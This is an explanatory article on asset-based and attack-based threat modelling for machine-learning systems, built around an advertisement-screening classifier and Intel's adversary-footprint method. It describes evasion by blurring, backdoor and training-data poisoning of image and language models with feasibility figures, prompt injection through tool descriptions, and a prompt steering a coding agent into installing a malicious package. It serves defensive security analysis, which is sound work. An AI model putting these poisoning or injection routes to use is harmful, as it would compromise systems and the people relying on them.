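# Asset-based and attack-based threat modelling for machine-learning systems

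## What does it mean to start from assets or from attacks?

Threat modelling is a structured way to work out how attack or misuse could harm a system and what to do about it. Software teams use it to find security problems while the design is still easy to change, and teams that build machine-learning systems now use adapted versions of it. An asset-based analysis starts from what the team must protect, and the team asks how somebody could read, change or withhold each asset. An attack-based analysis starts from known attacks, and the team asks whether somebody could carry out each one on its system.

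Suppose a platform uses a trained model to screen the images in advertisements and block those that break its rules. A team that starts from assets would first list what the platform has that matters. This might include the archive of past advertisements with reviewers' verdicts, the trained model, the correctness of each new verdict, and the images that clients have submitted but not yet published. A team that starts from attacks would first pick an entry from a published list of attacks. If the entry is evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that the model misjudges it, the team would ask whether an advertiser could do that on this platform.

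Advertisers already disguise advertisements that break the rules to get them past screening. *ARGUS* (2026), a paper on screening image-and-text advertisements, tested a conventionally fine-tuned model that caught about 71% of violating advertisements (a recall of 0.711). On 2,000 samples disguised by tricks such as blurring, or swapping words for others that sound alike, its recall fell to 0.440. The recall of the paper's proposed model fell by only 6.2% in relative terms, but that model still missed about a fifth of the disguised violations. Either approach to threat modelling should lead a team to consider blurred advertisements. A team that starts from assets would get there by asking how somebody could change the model's verdict, while a team that starts from attacks would find blurring on its list of attacks.

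### The parts of a machine-learning system

The model is only one part of such a system. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) explains the rest with an image classifier. Its makers collect training images X, each with a label from the set Y. For the advertisement filter, the labels would be "allowed" and "banned". A training run then adjusts the weights ω of the classifier F so that F(ω, X) ≈ Y, meaning that its outputs on the training images roughly match the labels. After deployment, the classifier receives new inputs and returns outputs, often with a confidence score. The team monitors its performance on these inputs and may use some of them in the next training run.

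Developers write the rules in ordinary software, but in a trained model an algorithm infers them from data, as *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) explains. This changes the security problem because there is no line reading "block this image" that a developer could review or correct. Developers change the model's behaviour indirectly, through the data or the training settings, and an attacker who can reach either can do the same. In places, the inferred rules also rely on a feature that merely happened to accompany the right answer. An attacker can search for these weaknesses using only ordinary inputs.

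Ordinary software still surrounds the model, including the upload form, the image store and the code that turns a score into a decision to publish. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, had full access to deployed systems with millions of users, and the vulnerabilities they found were often in the code that combined the outputs of several models. Making each model more accurate would not have fixed them. They also point out a difficulty specific to learned behaviour. When a model receives an input unlike its training data, the defender often cannot tell whether it is an attack or just something new in the world.

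### The security vocabulary

Security engineers classify harm to information by which of three properties it affects. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30 Rev. 1), published by the US standards institute NIST, defines confidentiality as keeping to the authorised limits on who may see information, integrity as guarding against its improper modification or destruction, and availability as timely and reliable access to it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe the three as an attacker's ability to read, write and withhold information.

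Machine-learning researchers use the same words slightly differently, which can confuse a mixed team. Grosse and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goal. They call corrupting training data an attack on availability if the goal is to make the whole classifier useless, and an attack on integrity if the goal is to make it fail on a few chosen inputs. By NIST's definitions, the corrupted data has lost its integrity in both cases. The labels are compatible because one describes the service and the other describes the data, but a team should write down which it means.

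Four more terms recur in everything that follows, and NIST defines them broadly:

- A threat is any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation, its assets or other people through an information system, by way of unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification, or by denial of service.
- A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat source could exploit, whether in the system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation.
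- Likelihood combines two estimates: how probable it is that the event occurs or that somebody initiates it, and how probable it is that the event then does harm.
- Impact is the magnitude of the harm to expect.

Risk is a function of likelihood and impact. For the advertisement filter, the threat event might be an advertiser uploading a banned advertisement with its text blurred. The vulnerability is that the model relies on how forbidden words usually look. The likelihood is high because advertisers have money at stake and the platform lets them upload images. The impact depends on what the advertisement sells.

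"Threat" here is broader than "attack", which covers only malicious activity. NIST's threat sources also include human error, equipment failure and natural disaster. In NIST's example, a server could go offline because of a denial-of-service attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut.

### Two meanings of "threat model"

Shostack wrote *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process* when he was in charge of threat modelling for Microsoft's secure-development programme. In it, he notes that people use "threat model" in two senses. Someone who asks "What's your threat model?" wants to know which dangers a design has to withstand, while someone who asks "Have you threat modeled that component?" wants to know whether anyone has analysed the design. He wrote that people at Microsoft almost always meant the analysis.

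In research papers on machine learning, "threat model" nearly always means the assumptions made about the attacker. Grosse and colleagues divide these into the attacker's knowledge (of the training data or the parameters, for example), capabilities (what the attacker can alter or observe) and goal. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses four dimensions for systems in which a language model acts through tools: position, knowledge, goal and persistence. Position covers whether the attacker is an outsider who can only plant content where the system will find it, a user with limited rights, or someone upstream who can tamper with a model or tool before it reaches the system.

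One set of assumptions became so common that Evtimov and colleagues call it the "standard" threat model for neural networks. The attacker replaces a correct input x with x′, where ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, so the altered input stays within a small distance ε of the original by some chosen measure. Researchers then report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after such changes. The bound makes the problem precise enough for proofs and competitions, but it fits the advertiser poorly. An advertiser who uploads the image can alter every pixel and has no reason to stay within ε. Even a plainly visible blur will do, as long as customers can still read the offer. Evtimov and colleagues object more generally that most relevant attackers either cannot make such tiny, exact changes or need not limit themselves to them.

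To test the assumptions, Grosse and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could actually access. All six attack types they examined were possible in at least some settings, but the published assumptions often overstated the attacker's access, such as control over a large share of the training data or the ability to send the model a very large number of queries. At a company where outsiders can access only 1% of the training data, for example, they would not have enough access for most published poisoning attacks.

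A defence that holds under a paper's threat model therefore holds against attackers who fit the paper's assumptions, but a team cannot treat that result as an analysis of its own system. The team can still check whether those assumptions are true of its system. For example, a backdoor attack plants examples in training data so that the trained model misbehaves when a chosen trigger appears. The attacker must be able to add examples to the training data and later submit an input that contains the trigger. The advertisement team can check whether its system allows both.

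### Assets, attackers, attacks and designs

Shostack uses a house to explain the possible starting points of the design exercise. People think about what they would hate to lose, such as family, jewellery and old photographs, about burglars, and about the building, with its walls, its picture window and a tree that anyone could climb. In software, these become assets, attackers and the design. Starting from the design is usually called system-based analysis. The team draws the system's parts and the data that flows between them, marks the boundaries where trust changes, and asks what could go wrong at each point, often using STRIDE, a list of six threat types from Microsoft. For the filter, the drawing would show the upload form, the image store, the model and the reviewers' queue.

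Practitioners disagree about what counts as an asset. Shostack reserves the word for things an attacker wants to read, tamper with or deny to their owner. He warns against counting every box in the diagram, and he does not consider a web server an asset. Microsoft's training page *Threat Modeling Focused Approaches* does list servers as assets, along with source code and security controls. This broader definition has some merit in machine learning, because an attacker can reach the model through the server that trains it. But it also makes the list longer and an asset-based analysis more like a system-based one.

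The other confusion is between attacks and attackers. *A Review of Asset-Centric Threat Modelling Approaches* (Nweke and Wolthusen, 2020) divides the field into asset-centric, attack-centric and system-centric methods, but defines attack-centric methods as those that focus on the attacker. An attacker-based analysis of the filter starts with people and their motives, such as a seller of counterfeit medicine who wants an advertisement published, or perhaps a competitor who wants honest advertisements blocked. An attack-based analysis starts with techniques, such as evasion, backdoors or copying the model through repeated queries. A team can take these from a catalogue such as MITRE ATLAS without knowing who would use them. Shostack doubted that "think like an attacker" was a reproducible process that people could learn, and suggested a small written set of standard attackers for teams that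 insist on starting that way. A catalogue of techniques avoids some of that difficulty, but doesn't show whether anyone has a reason to use them.

Labels for whole methods are even less reliable. Nweke and Wolthusen classify PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, as asset-centric. *TRACE* (Beyer, 2026), which compares nine methods and also proposes a new one, classifies it as attacker-centric. Both could be right, because PASTA begins with what the organisation values, but much of what distinguishes it is its analysis of attacks. In its seven stages, the team defines business objectives, sets the technical scope, takes the application apart, analyses threats, looks for weaknesses, simulates attacks and works out the remaining risk, in that order.

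### How the standards divide the field

NIST names three orientations for an analysis. A threat-oriented analysis starts by identifying threat sources and threat events. An asset/impact-oriented one starts with critical assets and the consequences the organisation fears, and works back to the events that could cause them. A vulnerability-oriented one starts with exploitable weaknesses, or with conditions that make harm more likely, and identifies the events that could take advantage of them.

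The international standard on information security risk draws a different distinction, between event-based and asset-based identification of risks. The foreword to ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), better known as ISO/IEC 27005:2022, lists this contrast among its main changes. PECB's *ISO/IEC 27005:2022*, a summary by a training and certification company, explains the two by level of detail. In the broader, event-based approach, the team considers risk sources, what they want and how they would affect interested parties, and sketches strategic scenarios to judge how bad the consequences would be. The asset-based approach examines particular assets with their threats and vulnerabilities, and produces operational scenarios detailed enough to estimate likelihood and choose a remedy.

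Going through a catalogue of technical attacks is the kind of detailed work that the standard classes as asset-based, so "event-based" does not mean "attack-based". The contents list of Standards Australia's *AS/NZS ISO/IEC 27005:2024* (2024), the Australian and New Zealand edition, places the examples of threats and vulnerabilities in the asset-based part of the annex. NIST's term "threat-oriented" is a closer match for attack-based analysis, though it also covers accidents and storms. The table gives the nearest equivalents.

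| The work begins with | Nweke and Wolthusen | NIST | ISO/IEC 27005:2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things to protect | Asset-centric | Asset/impact-oriented | Asset-based |
| Known attacks | Attack-centric, in part | Threat-oriented, starting from events | No separate name; example threats sit under asset-based |
| Likely attackers | Attack-centric | Threat-oriented, starting from sources | Event-based, which also covers accidental sources |
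| The system's design | System-centric | No direct equivalent | No direct equivalent |
| Known weaknesses | No direct equivalent | Vulnerability-oriented | Part of asset-based |

A method with "asset" in its name may not fit one row. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call their method asset-centric, and it is organised around assets, but it starts from a list of vulnerabilities that a team has already found. For each vulnerability, the team works out what an attacker could do to the data, the model or the outputs, and then which known attacks that would make possible.

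A finished analysis needs both assets and attacks. A team can't judge how much a listed attack matters until it knows what the attack would damage, and an asset that nobody could read, change or withhold faces no security threat. According to O'Reilly's *Scenario-Based Risk Assessment*, the British standard BS 7799-3 treats scenario-based and asset-based assessment as fundamentally identical, because the asset and the way it is compromised are the consequence at the end of the scenario. NIST also says that all its orientations use the same risk factors in a different order, but it adds that the starting point can bias the results, so that some risks go unidentified. It recommends a second pass from another orientation, for instance from assets after a first pass from threats.

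## How does an asset-based analysis of a machine-learning system work?

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel developed the most detailed asset-based method for machine-learning systems. A team using it first lists what attackers could do to each of its assets. This list is called the adversary footprint. The method also has an attack-based part, in which each known attack is broken down into the capabilities an attacker would need. The team then compares the two, and treats an attack as a threat to its system if the footprint includes all of those capabilities.

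The main argument for this in the Intel paper is reuse. A team that works from a catalogue such as MITRE ATLAS has to go back through its system for each step of each attack. With a footprint, the team examines the system once and can check newly published attacks against the result. Several teams can also share the attack descriptions, because they don't depend on any one product.

### Eight types of asset

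The authors sort the assets of a machine-learning system into eight types. For the advertisement filter they would look like this:

| Asset type | In the advertisement filter |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The images that clients upload |
| Outputs | The verdict, "allowed" or "banned" |
| Output details or explanations | The confidence score behind the verdict |
| Dataset | Past advertisements with reviewers' verdicts |
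| Model parameters | The weights, the intermediate values that the model computes for each image, and any updates to the weights |
| Validation or monitoring criteria | The error rate that the model must stay below |
| Validation or monitoring results | The measured error rates for each kind of advertisement |
| Hyperparameters | Training settings, including the rule that decides which uploads join the training data |

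Validation results are listed as assets because they show where the model still fails, which is useful to someone trying to publish a banned advertisement.

Other asset lists are longer than Intel's eight types. The one in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) also includes passwords and keys, source code, libraries, servers, storage and network equipment. The Intel analysis still covers a flaw in a storage server, but as a way to gain a capability over the dataset on that server. This keeps Intel's list short and close to Shostack's narrow use of "asset".

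The paper's definition of an asset is wider than its list of eight types, because it includes things that are valuable only because they protect something else or lead to it. Its example is a store of encrypted personal data. A thief needs both the data and the cryptographic key, but the key matters only because of the data. A team that uses the eight types therefore still has to ask what else protects them.

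### Nine capabilities

The Intel authors divide confidentiality into four kinds of reading and integrity into four kinds of writing, and leave availability whole.

| Capability | What the attacker can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Read the whole asset | An intruder downloads the archive of past advertisements |
| Partially inspect | Read some of it | A contractor sees only the images sent to them for labelling |
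| Indirectly inspect | Learn about it through something else | An advertiser submits many versions of an image and works out from the verdicts what the model reacts to |
| Monitor | Watch the asset in use | Somebody on the network sees when images reach the filter, but not the images |
| Make arbitrary changes | Change any part in any way | A malicious administrator replaces the weights |
| Make limited changes | Change only a part, or only in certain ways | An intruder alters stored training images so slightly that reviewers notice nothing |
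| Influence | Change it by way of something else | New training images shift the weights at the next training run |
| Contribute | Add to it without reading the rest | An advertiser uploads images that later join the training data |
| Withhold | Keep others from using it | A flood of uploads stops honest advertisements from getting a verdict |

If analysts record only that the training data's integrity is at risk, their note covers both an intruder who must break in to edit the archive and an advertiser who needs only an account to upload a picture.

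*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about security testing. Conventional testers record the attacker's network position, login status and privileges. The paper argues that testers of AI systems should record just as carefully what an attacker can influence, for example by uploading a document, publishing a web page, sending an email or giving feedback.

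### Why contributing is enough

A customer who places an order adds a row to a shop's database but can't read the other rows. In ordinary software, this is harmless if the program handles the row correctly. In machine learning, someone who adds data can change the rules the system applies to everyone. The Intel paper describes the ability to add data as uniquely common and damaging in AI. This ability is also enough for prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a language model will read it.

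In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents an attacker must add to a language model's training text to plant a backdoor. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

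Grosse and colleagues measured attackers' access as a share of the training data, but this seems to be the wrong measure, at least for language models. However, the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments was simple, and further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor that switched the model's language. They also did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product.

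An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a public web page would end up there. They found comment systems on 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages. When they simulated the rest of the process, 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those survived filtering:

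0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

So about 0.13% of attempts would succeed, and an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the final dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Doing this by hand would be a lot of work, but it is feasible with software that posts comments automatically. Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival. The models came to prefer the favoured company, but later fine-tuning removed much of the effect, especially in larger models. At 709 million parameters, less than 15% of the effect remained.

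Contributing can also work much faster. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who made up a ranking of the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists and put it on a personal website. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. A day is too short for a new training run, so despite the title, the page probably reached the chatbots through web search. In the Intel scheme, that is contributing to their inputs, not to their training data. A defender can remove a bad page from search results much more easily than from a trained model.

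### How capabilities spread

An attacker who gains one capability usually gains others with it. The Intel paper gives rules for identifying the others, so a team doesn't have to work out every consequence of every flaw from scratch.

A strong capability over an asset implies weaker ones. Someone who can make arbitrary changes to an asset can also make limited ones, influence the asset, contribute to it, read it and delete it. Someone who can make limited changes can also read part of the asset, influence it and contribute to it. Being able to read an asset never implies being able to write to it. Being able to contribute to an asset implies very little else, because contributors can influence or learn about only their own data.

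These implications are deliberately cautious. A flaw might let an intruder overwrite stored images but not read them, yet under the rule the team would assume the intruder can do both. The team can then argue that a capability doesn't apply in its case, instead of having to establish each weaker capability separately.

An attacker who controls one component of an asset has a weaker capability over the whole asset. Suppose a dataset D combines D₁, from a source the attacker controls, and D₂, from a trusted source. People inspect the images during labelling, so the attacker can make only limited changes to D₁. The attacker can't see D₂. The paper assigns this attacker the capability "contribute" over D as a whole. Another analyst might choose "limited changes", since its definition covers changing only part of an asset. Either choice leads to the same result for the backdoor attack below.

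The same rule explains prompt injection through tool descriptions, the texts that describe to a language model what an external program can do. The system joins these texts to the user's request before passing them to the model. An attacker who writes a tool's description can put anything in it, but can't see the request. The attacker can therefore only contribute to the complete prompt, but this may be enough to take over the model's behaviour.

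Capabilities also pass between assets that depend on each other. The training data determines the weights, and the weights and the input together determine the output. An attacker who contributes to the advertisement filter's training data therefore influences its weights and verdicts. In the other direction, an advertiser who sees verdicts can indirectly inspect the weights, and through them the training data, because models memorise some of what they train on. An attacker who can freely choose inputs and see the outputs may learn enough to build a copy of the model.

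Some of these dependencies form loops. Developers use monitoring results to choose new training settings, and those results depend on what users upload. An advertiser who uploads many odd images might therefore influence how the platform trains its next model without changing the settings directly.

An attacker who can observe something indirectly can't necessarily make sense of it. In the paper's example, an attacker measures how long a model takes to answer and infers its architecture from the timings. This indirect inspection lets the attacker inspect the architecture only because timing and architecture are related. If developers write the code so that it always takes the same time, the attacker learns nothing from the measurements.

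### Mapping the footprint

The team works through the stages of its system, grouped into data collection, training, and deployment. At each stage, it lists the assets present and uses its existing security analysis to find the places where an attacker could reach them. For each place, it records the capability an attacker would gain. If the capability depends on who the attacker is, such as an employee or an outsider, the team records each case separately. For assets that came from elsewhere, such as a bought-in model, it records its assumptions about what could have happened to them and its reasons for them.

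Going stage by stage is useful because an attacker can do different things to the same asset at different times. During collection, an attacker may be able to add to the training data. After deployment, the attacker can no longer change that data, but the model may still leak parts of it.

For the advertisement filter, part of the footprint might look like this, if the platform retrains its model on some of the images that clients upload:

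| Stage | Asset | Capability | How an attacker gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Training dataset | Contribute | An advertiser uploads images, and some join the training data after review |
| Training | Training dataset | Make arbitrary changes | An intruder tampers with the software library that crops and rotates images during training |
| Deployment | Inputs | Make arbitrary changes | An advertiser designs the whole image |
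| Deployment | Outputs | Partially inspect | An advertiser sees the verdicts on their own images |
| Deployment | Model parameters | Indirectly inspect | An advertiser compares many images with their verdicts |

The team should check that each capability really exists, because an attacker may not be able to use an apparent opening. Besides comments, Graf and colleagues examined automated advertisements, which also let outsiders place text on somebody else's web page. They found that this text doesn't appear in what a crawler extracts from the page. Buying such advertisements therefore doesn't let an attacker change a language model's training data, at least by that route.

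Engineers can do much of an asset-based analysis without knowing any attacks on machine learning. For example, a hardware specialist might find that an electrical fault can briefly alter a model's weights while it runs. The specialist only has to record this as a temporary change to the model's parameters during deployment. The attack descriptions then show which attacks such a change makes possible, such as evasion.

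### Breaking an attack into requirements

The paper's worked example is a backdoor attack on an image classifier that screens advertisements, much like the filter here. The trigger might be a pattern too faint for people to notice. The attacker gets it into training images labelled "allowed", so that banned advertisements with the same pattern will pass. The attacker must also be able to use the backdoor, and one who can't afford advertising space, for example, gains nothing from it.

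Published attacks get the trigger into the training data in several ways, and they need different capabilities:

| Where the attacker acts | Capability over the training data | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| In a public dataset | Make limited changes | The attacker usually hosts the dataset, must get the victim to use it and must keep the changes hard to see |
| During collection or in storage | Make limited changes | The attacker needs a foothold in the victim's systems, and the changes last until somebody restores an older copy |
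| While training runs | Make arbitrary changes | The attacker compromises something like the image-processing library. Teams rarely save the processed images, so the changes need not be subtle |
| Through the victim's own data collection | Contribute | The attacker submits harmless-looking images that contain the trigger, and reviewers must label them "allowed" |

The attacker who uses the platform's own data collection does not need access to its internal systems and never sees anyone else's images. The capability recorded as the requirement over the training data is therefore "contribute", the weakest in the table. Over the inputs, the recorded requirement is "make limited changes", because the attacker only has to add the trigger to an image.

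Recording the weakest sufficient capability keeps the team from overlooking easier versions of an attack. If the team recorded a backdoor attack as requiring limited changes to existing training data, it might conclude that a platform with well-protected storage is safe from backdoors, even though any advertiser could plant one through the upload form. Stronger capabilities don't need separate entries because the implication rule covers them. For example, an intruder who can rewrite the archive can also add to it.

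An attack may require less capability than is known today. According to the Intel paper, when researchers find a version of an attack that needs less access, they often publish it as a new attack. A description can therefore go out of date even if the team's system has not changed.

### Matching attacks to the footprint

Let AF be the adversary footprint, and let R(t) be the set of requirements for an attack t. The attack is in scope, meaning that the team should treat it as possible on its system, under this rule:

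t is in scope ⇔ ∀ r ∈ R(t), ∃ c ∈ AF such that c satisfies r

In words, for every requirement there must be at least one capability in the footprint that satisfies it. A capability does so if it concerns the same asset and is either the one required or one that implies it. For the backdoor attack,

R(backdoor) = {(training dataset, contribute), (inputs, make limited changes)}

In the footprint above, the advertiser's uploads directly satisfy the backdoor attack's requirement for control over the training dataset. The advertiser also designs the whole image and can add a trigger to it, which satisfies the requirement for control over inputs, so the attack is in scope.

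Now suppose the platform stops retraining on clients' images. This removes "contribute" from the footprint, but the attack stays in scope because an intruder who tampers with the image-processing library could make arbitrary changes to the training data, which implies the ability to contribute. Once the team also secures the library, nothing in the footprint satisfies the requirement. The team then records the attack as out of scope, along with the unmet requirement. If somebody later adds a new source of training images, the team can see from this record which conclusion to revisit.

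For an attack that is in scope, the team lists every capability that satisfies each requirement, along with the flaw or assumption behind it. This list shows where a defence could break the attack, which doesn't have to be at the original flaw. For example, a platform that can't easily retrain a backdoored filter could require a second, independently trained model to agree before publishing an advertisement. The Intel paper presents a program that matches capabilities to requirements automatically, but reports no comparison with other methods.

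### When the recorded minimum is too high

The backdoor entry overstates what some attacks require. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) studied backdoors whose trigger is an ordinary feature of a scene. A classifier might label every purple car as a bird. The attacker never has to change an input, because other people's photographs will contain purple cars. *Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) showed that natural-looking triggers such as sunglasses remain a practical threat in federated learning. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reported similar results for language models, finding that backdoors planted only through added training text could survive later clean training and respond to naturally occurring text.

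This makes little difference for the advertisement filter, since advertisers control their own images. It matters more for a system whose inputs come from its own cameras. Bagdasaryan and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants cars to mistake a certain billboard advertisement for a stop sign. The attacker can't alter what the cameras record, so the attack would be out of scope under the Intel entry. But a backdoor that responds to the advertisement itself would work in every car.

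The attackers in their study also bypass the training dataset. In federated learning, many devices train copies of a shared model on their own data and send back only the changes to the weights. A compromised device can send back changes that contain a backdoor. In the Intel scheme, these changes belong to the model's parameters, so the entry would be wrong about both the asset and the inputs.

A team can fix this by writing several entries for backdoors. An entry matches only when all its requirements are met, so alternative requirements need separate entries. One entry could cover triggers that the attacker adds, a second could cover natural triggers planted through training data, and a third could cover natural triggers planted through weight updates. Every team that shares the attack descriptions would benefit from the correction, but it would also have inherited the original mistake.

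### Larger systems

The paper also applies the method to two larger systems, following its own categories less closely. One is a company assistant that searches internal documents and adds what it finds to a language model's prompt. According to the paper's analysis, an attacker who wants the model to produce output that its filters should block must be able to write queries, get past the filter and receive the unfiltered output. The paper concludes that the filter is the weak point, while the document store has strong protection.

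The nine capabilities don't include getting past the filter, which is most of the attack. The team would already have to know that somebody could defeat the filter before it could learn anything from the matching. The matching is more useful in the backdoor example, because a team could record that clients' images join the training data without knowing that this allows a backdoor.

The other system is an AI agent that writes, builds and debugs programs. An attacker publishes a malicious software package under the same name as one of the company's internal packages. The attacker then writes a prompt that leads the agent to add that name to a project without specifying the package's source, and the build process downloads the malicious version. The attacker doesn't need direct access to the project's files, because the prompt influences the agent's output and the agent has permission to edit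 files and run builds.

This is a good use of the rules about how capabilities spread, but describing it requires assets such as the project's code, the environment in which the agent runs commands and the credentials for the company's package store. None of these is among the eight types, so a team that analyses an agent will have to add to the list whatever the agent can reach.

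## How does a list of assets become a list of threats?

A team can list everything it wants to protect and still not know how anyone could harm those assets. In *Should I Start Threat Modeling from Assets?*, Shostack quotes a warning from his 2014 book that there is "no direct line from assets to threats" and no prescribed steps for getting from one to the other. In his view, discussing assets produces at best a list of things to look for in the software. The team still needs another method to find threats, so it might as well begin with a model of the software.

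### Shostack's case against starting from assets

Part of his complaint is about the word "asset", which he separates into three meanings in *Assets, Again* on the Shostack + Friends Blog: things you want to protect, things attackers care about, and stepping stones. In the advertisement filter, the platform wants to protect the archive of past advertisements, an attacker wants an "allowed" verdict on a banned advertisement, and a reviewer's password is a stepping stone. People who use the word in different senses will write different lists for the same system.

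Shostack thinks these differences can mislead defenders. In *The Asset Trap*, he discusses a news report on the Russian attack that reached US government networks through the company SolarWinds. The reporter wondered whether the attackers had taken nuclear secrets, vaccine data or weapon designs, all of which the government values. Shostack guessed that the attackers most wanted the keys that mail servers use to sign outgoing email, which would let them forge convincing messages from officials. He admitted that he didn't know who was right, but doubted that the keys were on anyone's list of assets. The Intel definition of an asset would cover the keys, since they guard something of value. But a team would probably list them only after someone had thought of forging an official's email, and by then it would have found the threat without the list.

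Some assets are too abstract to help a team identify threats. Shostack's *Threat Modeling* (2014) includes reputation, share price and employee morale in its sample lists of assets, but warns of a "chasm" between such assets and any threat a team could mitigate.

His main example is a retail bank. Its most obvious asset is money, which moves between accounts only in the general ledger, often an old mainframe system, so a team might start there. But apart from the staff's own computers, almost every system at the bank can reach the ledger, including the website that shows customers their balance. Even the tax calculators, which should only read from it, can often move money. A team that lists every place from which somebody could reach the money ends up with a model of the bank's software. Building the model this way also takes more work, because the team needs extra people to explain the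 business processes and an extra layer to show how money moves.

Gunnar Peterson, who reviewed the book, accepted starting from software at a software company but thought it worked less well in banks, healthcare companies and supply chains. He argued that teams there do better by looking at accounts, confidential data and suppliers' access, because more of the organisation can take part and it is easier to link each threat to its effect on the business.

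Shostack answered that where to start depends on who you are. A consultant working with a bank's senior managers may have to start from the money, because the managers don't know how their systems connect. Developers should start from the software because they know it best, and the analysts and architects around them already translate the business's needs into requirements. He agreed that assets help explain what a threat would mean for the business, but in his experience they come up after the team has found a problem in the software.

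A diagram of a running machine-learning system can omit important assets. The bank example doesn't show this problem because the ledger is part of the bank's running system and so appears in its diagram. The advertisement filter doesn't need its training archive to screen uploads, so a diagram of the screening service may leave the archive out. The engineers who run the service may not even know how reviewers label images. A list of assets for each stage of the system's life would include the archive.

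### STRIDE

Many teams that start from a diagram find threats with STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised. Each of its six types of threat violates one security property. The definitions below follow Shostack, with examples for the advertisement filter.

| Threat | Property it violates | Meaning | In the advertisement filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Impersonating someone or something | An intruder logs in as a reviewer |
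| Tampering | Integrity | Modifying data or code | An intruder changes verdicts in the archive |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Claiming not to have done something | A reviewer denies approving a banned advertisement |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to someone without permission to see it | A competitor sees an unpublished advertisement |
| Denial of service | Availability | Denying or degrading service | A flood of uploads delays every verdict |
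| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Gaining capabilities without permission | A client's account gains the power to overrule the filter |

Some parts of a diagram have standard pairings with threat types. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) gives the example of data stores and information disclosure. Shostack advises teams to brainstorm first and turn to STRIDE when they get stuck.

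### Labelled data in STRIDE-AI

In *STRIDE-AI* (2021), Mauri and Damiani apply the six STRIDE threat types to the assets of a machine-learning system, which they sort into data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts. They examine the data in detail, listing seven assets that follow the system's life cycle, from its written requirements and raw data to the results of the finished model. For each one, they record how it can fail, which security properties the failure would violate and which STRIDE threats correspond to those properties.

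The advertisement filter's archive is classed as labelled data. The 2022 version of the method uses failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering technique that began in the military, to find out how the archive can fail. The team writes down what the asset should do and what it needs from other assets, then looks for defects that would stop it from working as intended. Among other things, the team asks what has gone wrong with the asset before and how somebody could misuse it.

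The model learns from the archive which images the platform allows. According to Mauri and Damiani, labelled data fails when enough items are missing, enough items are spurious, or enough labels are wrong because somebody changed them. Any of these can shift the trained model's boundary between classes, which in the filter would be "allowed" and "banned".

Mauri and Damiani link these failures to two properties, authenticity and integrity, whose corresponding STRIDE threats are spoofing and tampering. Up to this point, the analysis works from the asset and uses no list of attacks. In the last stage, the team checks whether known attacks show the system to be vulnerable. For labelled data, Mauri and Damiani mention attackers who add random samples until no model trained on the data is useful, and attackers who plant a backdoor by inserting examples or changing labels.

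### Threats that the tables can miss

A team that follows this procedure depends on the tables that link assets, properties and threats, and the entry for labelled data has gaps. It lists two properties, but availability is not one of them, even though the entry includes an attack on availability, flooding with random samples. It also omits confidentiality, although Mauri and Damiani define it for training sets.

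Let f be a labelled training set and F the model that a team trains on it. Suppose the team removes one entry e from f, puts a random entry r in its place and trains a second model:

F′ = the model trained on f − {e} + {r}

The training set is confidential if an observer can learn no more about e from F than from F′. That is, including an advertisement in the archive should not let users of the filter learn more about that advertisement.

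A nearest-neighbour classifier fails this test completely. It gives each new item x the label of the closest training item pₓ, so F(x) = f(pₓ). The training set is part of the model, so anyone who receives the model also receives the data. But a team that relied on the entry for labelled data would record only spoofing and tampering as threats to the archive and would not consider whether the filter leaks it. A team using the Intel method would consider this because the method's rules for dependent assets cover attackers learning about training data through the model's outputs.

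Mauri and Damiani's definition of integrity requires that unauthorised third parties cannot change or add to the information in the system. Read literally, this doesn't cover an advertiser who uses a normal account to plant a backdoor, because the platform itself adds the images to its training data. To cover this attack, the team would have to decide that permission to submit an advertisement does not include permission to influence the model.

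### From a threat type to a real threat

"Tampering with labelled data" is still too vague for an engineer to act on. Mauri and Damiani show how to make it specific, using the example of a system that predicts equipment failures for a renewable-energy company. Sensors at power stations pass readings to a card that signs them and sends them to the company's platform. The company adds labels there and streams the labelled data to a second platform, which trains the model.

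To spoof, an attacker would pose as one platform to the other. For tampering, Mauri and Damiani draw a threat tree, a diagram that divides a threat into the ways an attacker could carry it out. One branch covers adding false items to the stream, and the other covers changing the labels on genuine items. The analyst can delete the first branch because the cards sign the readings. The second branch stays because the company adds the labels after the card signs, so the signature doesn't protect them. The analyst then gives the remaining threats a rough risk score.

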